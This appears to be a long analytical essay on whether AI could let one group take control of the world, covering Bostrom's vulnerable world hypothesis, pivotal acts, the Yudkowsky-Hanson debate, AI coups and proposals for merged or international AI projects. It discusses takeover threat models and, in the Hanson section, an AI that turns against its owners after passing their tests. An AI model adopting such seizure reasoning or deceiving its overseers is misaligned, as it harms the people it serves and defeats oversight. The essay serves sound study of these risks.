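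Defenders benefit from getting access to a model before attackers do, as a simple calculation shows. Say an attacker has found 100 flaws in a program and needs only one that the defenders have missed. If the defenders have an independent 90% chance of fixing each flaw, their chance of fixing all 100 is about 0.003%. At 99% it is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Defenders who search separately must therefore be nearly perfect. If they run the same model as the attacker and run it first, they will find many of the same flaws, and their chance of fixing all 100 will be much better than 0.003%.

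Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, is meant to give defenders a head start. But a patch protects only the computers on which somebody installs it, and a small water company may take months to do so. Anthropic alone is also choosing whom to protect. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A similar time limit on exclusive access to powerful hacking models would help defenders prepare without giving a few insiders a permanent advantage.

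Wide access also carries risks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, describes a prototype virus that researchers built as a warning. It runs on freely downloadable AI models and uses the processors of the computers it infects to plan its next infections, so whoever released it wouldn't have to pay for the computing power. A group that released something similar could do a great deal of damage, but this wouldn't give it control of the affected countries, just as Aum's attacks didn't give it control of Japan.

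### When copying comes too late

Copying protects people only if it happens before the leader can use its advantage. Roughly, they are safe if

time to copy + time to deploy < time the leader needs to act.

Copying a leader's technology protects a rival only if the rival can catch up before the leader uses its advantage to win. Suppose a leader needs 18 months to build a robot army. A rival that copies the AI in four months and takes ten more to build its own forces is ready four months before the leader. But if the leader can disable the rival's data centres in a week, a four-month lag is too long. The Soviet Union caught up in time with the atomic bomb, copying it before the United States had enough bombs to win a war. A leader can also delay its rival, for example by buying up the chips the rival needs.

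The copied capability must also be useful for resistance. A rifle lets its owner fight back, and a model that finds software flaws lets a bank repair its own. Wider access to sarin would not have protected the passengers attacked on the Tokyo subway. The threat of retaliation can make even purely destructive weapons protective, as it has between nuclear powers, but only against an enemy that can be located and has something to lose. It works badly against a group that welcomes Armageddon, and it is little help to citizens whose own government has turned on them, since they would be striking the places where they live.

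## The argument that one group should take control first

A group that expects others to copy a dangerous technology soon might decide to stop them while it still can. Even members who don't want power for its own sake might think that somebody will end up in charge, and that their group would do less damage than anyone else.

That reasoning mixes a prediction that control of the world will become centralised with a recommendation that it should. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom called the prediction "more likely true than not". He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expected better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, although widespread cryptography might hinder it.

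The trend is bumpier than this. The United Nations had 51 members when it started in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because the European empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. Bostrom's prediction also has no date. Someone who expects a world government within a thousand years could still want to spend the first nine hundred without one, so the recommendation needs an argument of its own. It goes roughly like this:

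1. Technology will give many people or states the power to devastate civilisation.
2. They won't be able to restrain one another.
3. A single authority could restrain all of them.
4. A capable and well-meaning group can set up that authority before the disaster happens, and before a worse group does.

If all four premises are true, it seems the group should take control first. Bostrom has done the most to develop the first three premises, though he does not endorse the conclusion. The fourth premise is much harder to defend than the others.

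### Drawing from the urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it was lucky that real atomic bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

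Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

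Governments could cause the disaster too. If a new weapon let whoever struck first win safely, every state might prefer that nobody used it but still feel pressure to use it before an enemy did. The two powers Gubrud describes, with weapons factories that quickly copy themselves, would be in this position.

Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's idea with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such technologies are extremely unlikely even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Nielsen illustrates how a civilisation could be wrong about which world it lives in with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen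 and a strong spark might set the whole surface on fire.

Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That may justify looking for black balls, but not a takeover, because the hypothesis doesn't imply that a black ball is coming soon, or that it will come before a cheap defence against it.

### How good the policing would have to be

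Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easy method of mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million of the world's roughly eight billion people is 8,000. If each of them tried to destroy a city, an authority that stopped 99% of them would still lose 80 cities. To expect to lose fewer than one city, it would have to stop about 99.99% of them.

Bostrom describes a system that might manage this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost about 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't recommend it, and he doesn't conclude whether stronger surveillance or world governance would be good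 overall. But he worries that people may have only days or hours to react to a black ball, while such a system takes years to build.

Other defences might make such control unnecessary. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a biological black ball. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people can identify black balls and avoid inventing them. He compares this to a good mechanic's mental map of a car. The comparison makes the task look easier than it is, since a mechanic works on a machine that somebody has already designed and built. A detailed map could also show an attacker where to look.

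Ćirković adds that totalitarian rule may itself produce people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. But even if repression doubled the number of would-be destroyers to 16,000, an authority that stopped 99.99% of them could expect to lose 1.6 cities instead of 0.8, which is far better than having no policing. An authority that stopped only half of them would achieve nothing, because the 8,000 it missed would equal the number there would have been without repression. Ćirković's effect therefore matters most for the many regimes that are brutal but not very competent.

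### From "somebody should" to "we should"

Bostrom says that to deal with black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency, not necessarily by fully legitimate means. Someone who accepts this could easily go on to decide which superpower, or which company, ought to have that position.

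Yudkowsky came closer to taking that step in his 2008 post "Singletons Rule OK", part of the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He argued that if many independent powers could attack one another, they would waste enormous resources on defence and deterrence. They would also race to grab resources in space, and whoever grabbed them fastest would leave the most descendants. And if nobody could enforce any rule everywhere, nobody could stop a sadist in a distant star system from torturing huge numbers of conscious simulated minds.

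In the same debate, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, described how a state might take control using *brain emulations*, hypothetical software copies of human brains that could work as people do. Hanson quotes him as saying that a state with a lead in emulations could fill their ranks with nationalists or ideologues who monitored one another. It could then "disarm the world's dictatorships" and solve problems that need collective action. Shulman was partly replying to Hanson, who expected ordinary people to keep their wealth in a world full of emulations. That would require people to be able to control the emulations, and Shulman argued that if they could, somebody could also use controlled emulations to take over the world.

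Many people would be glad to see the world's dictatorships disarmed, but some of them have nuclear weapons and might use them if they expected to be disarmed. The plan also requires a workforce selected for loyalty, whose members report on one another. Whoever selected that workforce could use it to become a dictator at home.

Yudkowsky later popularised the more limited idea of a *pivotal act*, a single action that uses powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example in the essay "AGI Ruin" (2022) was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He said that he didn't advocate this, and that the example slightly overstated how much power a group would need.

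A group that performed a pivotal act wouldn't have to collect taxes or govern anyone, but to make the effect last it would need most of the power of what Bostrom calls a singleton. Chipmakers would start rebuilding their factories the next day, so the group would have to find and destroy the new chips too, against governments that would regard the first attack as an act of war. It would then hold a permanent veto over an important part of every economy and have to defend itself against every army.

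Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Other developers and governments have reason to fear a laboratory that intends to disable their work by force, and less reason to cooperate with it on safety. Critch preferred that AI developers demonstrate the dangers and leave enforcement to outside institutions. His approach depends on those institutions acting in time, which Yudkowsky doubted.

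### Talking ourselves into a race

Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", the post that "Singletons Rule OK" answers, makes a broader version of the same point. In a total war, he wrote, each side believes the other will accept nothing less than complete victory, so it refuses to trade or cooperate and tolerates little dissent at home. A total war is self-fulfilling, because it exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. Almost any new technology creates winners and losers, so people can describe almost any new technology as a battle their side must win. Hanson noted that governments have wasted a lot of money on such races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

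People still talk this way. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that the "Free World" can win the race to human-level AI. Chinese officers who read it would have good reason to ask for a bigger budget.

Yudkowsky replied that predictions of a race can be self-fulfilling only on a "steep slope", where rivals can stay level by sharing. At a "cliff", where capability jumps suddenly, one project gets the option of taking over regardless of what anyone believed beforehand. He thought nanotechnology was probably a slope and AI probably a cliff.

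Invented payoffs can illustrate how far this reply works. Suppose two projects each decide whether to share or race. If both share, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 4. If only one races, the one that shares gets nothing, and the racer's payoff depends on the technology and on what the winner wants.

| Situation | Payoff from racing while the other shares | When sharing is the better choice |
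| --- | --- | --- |
| Steep slope | 7 | If the other project is more than 57% likely to share |
| Cliff, and both projects want to rule | 1,000 | Never |
| Cliff, and neither project wants to rule | 9 | If the other project is more than 80% likely to share |

On the slope, two projects will share if they trust each other and race if each expects the other to race. At a cliff where both want to rule, trust makes no difference, as Yudkowsky said. But his figure of 1,000 for taking over the universe, compared with 10 for trading, came from an example about an AI indifferent to people. He also insisted that a group that could become a singleton might choose not to. If neither project much wants to rule, and each would race only for fear that the other will, then expectations matter at a cliff too, and the projects need even more trust there than on the slope. Hanson's warning therefore applies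 to more cases than Yudkowsky allowed.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued about whether "total war" was a fair name for trying to build a benevolent AI that would take over the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that he hadn't stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson asked whether a human stepping on an ant is fighting a total war. It might well look like one to the ant. He worried about a human who announced that he was going to step on the ant and had badly underestimated it. If new AI systems can't take over easily, projects that announce plans to do so could start a serious and needless conflict.

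Hanson accepted the fourth premise under certain conditions. He agreed that if a much smarter AI could take over the world and nobody could stop every other attempt to build one, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with a safe one. He said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition. But he doubted that AI would improve so suddenly, and he thought the claim needed a much better argument.

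### A tyranny with no neighbours

The group that takes control might turn out to be cruel, or hand power to someone who is. Past tyrannies have often ended because of other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's Reich fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao.

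Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime lasts only if it can find successors who still believe in it. That is difficult while freer countries exist, because to keep up with them the regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which tends to demoralise them. A world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals and there would be no outside world. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem. A ruler who could leave his powers to an AI with fixed aims might solve it permanently.

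Bostrom lists several other ways the outside world limits the damage a bad state can do. More successful states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas and technology may spread to it from abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* makes a related point about ordinary bad policy. People who dislike their government's laws can sometimes move to another country, but nobody could move away from a world government.

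A reader of Caplan's 2005 post replied that a world government would also deprive a would-be dictator of a foreign enemy, a common excuse for emergency powers. That is true, but rulers have usually been able to find enemies at home. Stalin's purges killed hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens, and although many were killed as supposed foreign agents, he would presumably have accused them of something else if there had been no foreign powers.

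According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. He also warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could lead people to create such a government. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) replies to people who stress the risks of government that there are "also risks of anarchy". Both are right, so Caplan's argument can't settle whether a world authority is worth having. It does raise the standard of proof for creating one, because the mistake might be permanent, whereas mistakes about national governments usually last decades.

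### Who would win, and how sure they would be

The fourth premise requires a group that is both capable and well-meaning, but a race selects only for capability. A project that pauses to test its AI, or to ask other people what they want, is more likely to lose to one that doesn't. The winning group may also not stay in charge. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology to a private company. Well-meaning founders who spent years justifying a takeover by people like themselves could therefore end up carrying one out for whoever was president at the time.

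Intelligent, well-meaning people can be wrong about this kind of decision. James Miller, an economist who joined the 2008 debate, reminded Hanson that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons. The Cold War ended without the nuclear war that both men feared. That doesn't prove they misjudged the odds, since the world may have been lucky. But von Neumann's first strike would certainly have killed millions of people, and the war was avoided without it.

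Bostrom and two colleagues describe a related problem, the *unilateralist's curse*. When several well-meaning groups can each act alone, the one that acts tends to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. Suppose that taking control would be a disaster, and that each group has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is necessary. The chance of disaster is 5% with one group, 40% with ten, and 79% with thirty. The curse is weaker at a true cliff, because only one or two projects would be able to take over. But long before that, dozens of people can make the mistake of starting a race. A group should therefore be suspicious of its own conclusion if other well-informed groups with similar values have reached the opposite one.

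It is also unclear what would give any group the right to take control. Eight billion people would have to live under the new authority, and hardly any of them would have chosen it. An authority whose subjects reject it also needs more guards and surveillance, and the people who do this work may rebel.

Yudkowsky tried to answer part of this objection by proposing what he calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, instead of at its builders' politics. He argued that two projects with this goal could cooperate more easily than a project devoted to libertarianism and one devoted to social democracy. Perhaps they could, but everyone else would still have to trust the builders' account of what the AI was built to do, and a dictator could make the same claim about his own AI.

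### Agreement instead of seizure

None of the first three premises implies that anybody should seize power. A singleton can also form by agreement, and Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. He thinks a singleton created before anyone had a decisive technology might share its benefits more fairly than one created by the winner. As a fallback if no AI could improve fast enough to take over, even Yudkowsky wanted people who had become software to set up a constitutional system controlled by majority vote.

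A treaty body with much narrower powers than a singleton might be enough. It could inspect AI data centres or DNA laboratories without controlling anybody's taxes or territory, and this might remove the danger from one technology. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of biological materials. Nielsen would like to redesign markets and other liberal institutions to reward protective technology, which would keep most of the benefits of open science.

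Countries may not sign treaties in time. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Bostrom uses the Cold War to argue that people can't count on last-minute cooperation, even when everybody can see the danger.

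An authority created by agreement could also be abused later. A world surveillance system that began with a fair vote would be just as useful to someone who later captured it, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must approve any use. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because people might otherwise build a careless one in a panic.

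By 2025, Yudkowsky was campaigning for an international treaty to ban building superintelligent AI. He and Nate Soares argued for the ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the ground that nobody knows how to make such an AI safe. If they are right, the fourth premise fails for AI, because even a well-intentioned group would not know how to build it safely.

### One project or several

Since late 2024 the argument has become more practical, focusing on whether to merge the leading AI companies' work into one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission a year later with the same comparison, but it leaves the companies separate. It combines the Energy Department's computers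 and scientific data for research with AI.

Supporters of a merger hope it would end the race between American companies, protect their secrets better and give the United States a longer lead over China. Miller already hoped in 2008 for an American lead so large that China wouldn't try to win and the US military could take its time.

The extra lead might be small. Suppose three equal companies pooled their chips, giving the merged project three times as much computing power as each had before. At the thirtyfold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, this one-time gain equals about four months of growth. Those months could matter a great deal just before an intelligence explosion, but only if the project spent them on testing.

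A merger could also make the race with China worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that other states would see a Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for domination and would sabotage it, perhaps by attacking its data centres. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, which is the usual reason for racing, then rivals have an equally strong reason to stop the leader by force. A government that won the race would also have to be trusted with that power over its own citizens.

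The risk of a takeover from inside depends on who controls the merged project. A national project would put the army and the best AI under the same head of state. Staff who refused an order would have no rival company to join, and outsiders would have no comparable AI to check the project's models for secret loyalties. In the 2026 dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue the government because it was a separate company and not a division of a government project.

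Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake. They found it unclear whether merging would improve security or slow the race, but thought it would probably make dangerous concentrations of power more likely. Having several companies is also risky, since each additional one is another place where somebody could attempt a coup or lose control of an AI. But a government can regulate them all without owning the most powerful one.

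An international project might spread control more widely. MacAskill and Hadshar proposed in 2025 that democracies copy Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it, so the United States started with about 61% of the vote, and its share fell as other countries joined. This arrangement gave the technological leader a reason to take part and its partners a growing say.

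Votes would protect the governments in an international AI project only if those governments also had some physical control over it. If all the data centres were in Texas, an American president could ignore the vote and send in troops. The members could put the data centres in several countries and require each country's approval to run the largest models, although this would slow the project down and give spies more targets. These safeguards could make it harder for one government to take over, but the member governments would together control the most powerful technology in the world.

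## Who has to prove what

Treaties, shared AI projects and bans all impose heavy burdens, so the likelihood of a takeover matters. Hanson has long held that anyone who predicts one has to make the case. In September 1998, he asked Yudkowsky on a mailing list to clarify an argument for a sudden breakthrough in AI that seemed muddled to him. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: AI big wins*.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about this in 2008, in a debate they later published as a book. Hanson argued that people can treat almost any technology as winner-take-all, so someone who thinks AI is far more so than every technology before it needs "a damn good additional argument". He was claiming that Yudkowsky had the *burden of argument*, the duty to give positive reasons for a claim before others need to accept or rebut it.

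The size of that burden depends on how likely the listener already thinks the claim is. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Moving from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) takes evidence 11 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Moving from 1% to 50% takes evidence 99 times as likely. One good medical test can provide a factor of 11, but a factor of 99 is a lot to expect from an analogy.

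### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson's test case was UberTool, the imaginary company that improves its tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked his readers to judge its business plan as investors. Tools often help improve one another in a loop, and now and then a set of them improves very quickly together. Hanson thought such bursts usually end soon, and that only three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool's payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, but investors would still need a reason to believe it had that chance.

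Hanson's real-life example is Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers were unusually good at improving one another and knew in some detail what the tools would look like. Engelbart never claimed that he could take over the world. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson notes that the tools don't seem to have made Engelbart's team radically productive, even at making better tools. He doubts that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped the team much, and he asks why a small team of AI minds should do better.

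Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He compared it to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code can produce a version that is 50% faster but no better at optimising, so the gain comes only once. Similarly, easier cutting and pasting might make a writer look 20% more productive while making her only 2% better at the thinking that leads to the next tool. Engelbart also relied on outsiders for most of his progress. If a team creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work adds only 0.5% to the total. Yudkowsky thought a tool that was itself a mind would be different, because it could take over more and more of the outsiders' work.

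Engelbart's failure is weak evidence for either side. If one UberTool plan in ten succeeded, a single team would still fail 90% of the time. A hundred failures would be much stronger evidence, because at those odds the chance that all hundred would fail is about 0.003%. Hundreds of companies have used their own tools to build better ones, and none rules the world. Whether those failures are evidence that AI would fail too depends on whether the companies were attempting anything similar.

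### Choosing what to compare AI with

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. Hanson's main reference class was a series of jumps in the growth rate, caused by animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He relied on ideas from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases. Yudkowsky thought the only events comparable to self-improving AI were the emergence of the first living things and perhaps that of the human brain. He complained that calling brains, farming and AI by one name nearly settled the question in advance.

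Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula, shows how much the choice matters. It estimates the chance of an event from a few past cases by adding one to the number of times the event happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first total by the second.

| Reference class | Cases | Takeovers | Estimated chance next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farming and industry | 2 | 0 | 25% |
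| First life and human brains | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| All four together | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| A hundred toolmaking companies | 100 | 0 | 1% |

None of these numbers is a serious forecast for AI. Every row uses the same history, but the answers range from 1% to 75%.

Yudkowsky defended his choice with an invented conversation, set before humans took over the planet, in which a sceptic makes two arguments that sound sensible but turned out to be wrong. The first is that chimpanzees will do 95% as well as early humans because they share 95% of their genes. The second is that even if chimpanzees do worse, humans will find it worthwhile to trade with them.

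Hanson replied that chimpanzees had no way to copy the crucial changes in the human brain, because useful genes rarely cross between species. Ideas leak far more easily between humans, so he asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs. Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs did share their improvements, a human could not install a better brain.

That answer is about AI against humanity. Hanson's question is the important one for a small group of people trying to rule everyone else, because the group's rivals would have AI too. Human brains allowed our species to take over the world, but no group of humans ended up ruling all the others.

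Hanson's trend also gives less precise forecasts than it seems to. In 2008 he said that past transitions pointed to a change lasting a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. By early 2023, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the transition would last roughly a decade and lead to doubling every few months or faster, though no new transition had occurred in between. The difference matters a great deal to a small group, because its rivals could do much more in a decade than in a year or two. Hanson himself gave a 25% to 50% chance that the trend would not continue roughly as before.

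*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects this method. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would kill everyone on Earth, we would work out what the bomb does, and it wouldn't matter that the explosion was faster than any past economic change. A reply in the comments, apparently from Hanson, says that critics who call his rates arbitrary offer no other basis for estimating them. The reply has a point, because physicists know how bombs work, but nobody has an equally good model of automated research. Yudkowsky claimed only "loose, qualitative conclusions" for his own account of causes.

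### Claims that only sound specific

Yudkowsky also denied that his claim was the unusual one. As far as he could tell, AI was winner-take-all "without special effort", and avoiding that outcome would be difficult. If so, people who expect power to stay dispersed have to explain how. But calling an outcome the default isn't an argument for it, and Hanson could equally call gradual change the default and point to farming and industry.

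In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a more general reason why a startling forecast might need little support. He described a man about to play a new lottery who put his chances at fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. "You will lose" sounds like a confident prediction, but it follows from the number of possible tickets. Yudkowsky called such a statement an *antiprediction*. In another example, from LessWrong, if we have no idea whether a process takes nanoseconds or centuries, we can say it probably won't take between one and three years.

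Yudkowsky applied this to the speed of an intelligence explosion. A processor that performs two billion operations a second takes about a week to perform 10^15 of them in sequence, and more than a century to perform 10^19. He considered the range between those numbers fairly narrow, so he thought an explosive self-improvement would probably take either less than a week or more than a century, and that a faster AI would overtake any slow one.

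DanielLC, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of the essay, objected that only "less than a week or more than a century" is an antiprediction. "Less than a week" on its own needs further evidence. Yudkowsky's point about faster AIs is meant to supply that evidence, but it helps only if very fast designs are possible.

A bigger problem with the argument is that its answer depends on the range of times we start with. If we spread our uncertainty evenly over powers of ten, from the shortest interval that means anything in physics to the age of the universe, the stretch between a week and a century gets only 6% of the probability. But most of the times on that scale are too short for any computer to do anything. If the range runs from one second to 300 years, the same stretch gets 37%. If building and testing a better system takes at least a day, and we start the range there, it gets 74%.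 So the argument gives little support to a takeoff of less than a week unless we already know that development can be extremely fast.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Sceptics often count the things that must all go right for a takeover. If a plan needs five things, each with an independent 80% chance, it works 0.8^5 of the time, or 33%. At 50% each, it works 3% of the time. Believers count the ways it could happen. With three independent routes at 10% each, the chance that at least one works is

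1 − 0.9^3 = 27%.

Yudkowsky quoted a remark that lawyers avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money, or out of jealousy, or for revenge. Listing alternatives makes them sound unsure, even though the killing is more probable if any one of the three motives would be enough.

Both calculations give the wrong answer when the parts aren't independent. Suppose a takeover plan has five premises, and there is a 50% chance that AI progress is explosive. If it is, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, so a sceptic who multiplies the five gets about 3%. The right answer is about 30%, because when one premise is true the others probably are too.

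Believers can make the matching mistake of treating the routes to power as independent. Suppose all three routes require AI much stronger than anyone else's, which has a 20% chance, and each route then works half the time. Each route has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 17.5%, not the 27% it would be if they were independent. Believers can also count the same route twice. If "hack the army's robots" and "corrupt the army's AI" describe the same plan, there are only two routes, and even if those are independent, the chance that at least one works is 19%, not 27%.

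The overall probability also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. A sceptic who splits five steps into ten and gives each a seemingly high 80% lowers the overall probability from 33% to 11% without any new evidence. Each step's probability needs to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

A bet in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay shows how much difference such an assumption makes. A reader called Unknown paid him $10, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI without attention to its safety and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet favors Yudkowsky only if he thinks the world has less than a 1% chance of surviving such an AI. He could still put the overall chance of an AI takeover much lower than 99%, because he owes nothing unless somebody builds one.

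Most takeover arguments combine required steps with alternative routes. In the AI coup that Davidson and his colleagues describe, a plotter needs capable AI and any one of three further advantages. If, to use invented numbers, capable AI has a 50% chance and each advantage then gives an independent 10% chance of success, the total is about 14%. The required step lowers the total and the extra routes raise it, so "it needs too many steps" and "there are so many ways it could happen" can both be fair comments on the same argument.

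### Three critics and what they leave standing

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the growth premise behind the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this claim is extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence, and he doubts that they have it. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, and cites a finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that a single slow stage can hold up a whole process, that computers run into physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in performance.

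One reply is that the chips kept improving, because the industry kept adding researchers. If AI systems can do research, a company can add researchers by copying them. Whether that would outpace the growing difficulty is an empirical question, and the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues so far slightly favor the view that it wouldn't. But even if Thorstad is entirely right, a president could still stage a coup with obedient robot soldiers. They would need to be only about as capable as human soldiers, which doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

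In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on what happens after an invention. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around the new machines. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. People control how much power they give an AI system, and in dangerous settings they usually give it slowly.

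Most executives say AI has changed their firms little so far, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The account fits a takeover less well, because a plotter needs AI only in his own laboratory, or in part of the army and a few ministries, rather than across the whole economy. A head of state can order officials to adopt it, and fear of a foreign rival may make them do so faster. Their case is therefore much stronger against a company that hopes to outgrow the rest of the world economy than against a president who already commands the institutions he wants to automate.

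Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that claims about the worst outcomes need separate support for each of four stages: a first failure, its spread, the failure of people's attempts to stop it, and the loss of any way to recover. For example, they argue that gradually handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself establish that humanity has lost control for good, since people may still be able to replace the systems or change the rules. By the same reasoning, showing that AI concentrates power would not show that the result is a permanent catastrophe.

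That is a fair demand to make of someone who predicts a permanent world dictatorship. But a seizure of power can be terrible without being permanent, and someone who predicts ten years of military rule in one country has much less to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki also refuse to multiply capability, autonomy and access together in a single formula for all AI risk, because different routes to harm depend on different factors. A system with little autonomy can still do great harm if people want to use it that way.

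### What AI progress did to Hanson's case

Hanson restated his position in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made many more people worry about AI, and his conclusion had hardly changed. According to the extracts in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still thought the scenario of a sudden takeover by one AI rested on many unlikely assumptions. One small venture would have to find a single enormously powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it. Its system would have to manage its own huge internal organisation, have goals of its own, and turn against its owners after passing their tests, all before anybody noticed. Hanson also recalled that people had feared imminent mass automation about every thirty years since the 1930s, and had been wrong each time.

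OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks later, so this statement doesn't show what he would think of the AI agents of 2026. Later developments have counted against some of his earlier views. In 2008 he expected brain emulations to arrive before other human-level AI, and he accepted the opinion of most veteran AI researchers that programming such AI directly would take many more decades. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while AI systems that learn from data now write software and find security flaws.

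Hanson's view of how innovations spread has done better. Yudkowsky had asked whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outrun human society. The leading systems have come from large companies that buy enormous numbers of chips, and the systems they make public stay within months of one another. Hanson's side of the debate would predict this, at least while humans still do much of the research.

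A takeover by people requires fewer of the assumptions on his list. The AI doesn't need goals of its own, because the plotters supply them. It also doesn't have to escape its owners' notice if the owners are the plotters, though they would have to hide what it was doing from colleagues, auditors and the government. To take over one state, they don't need to become stronger than the rest of the world.

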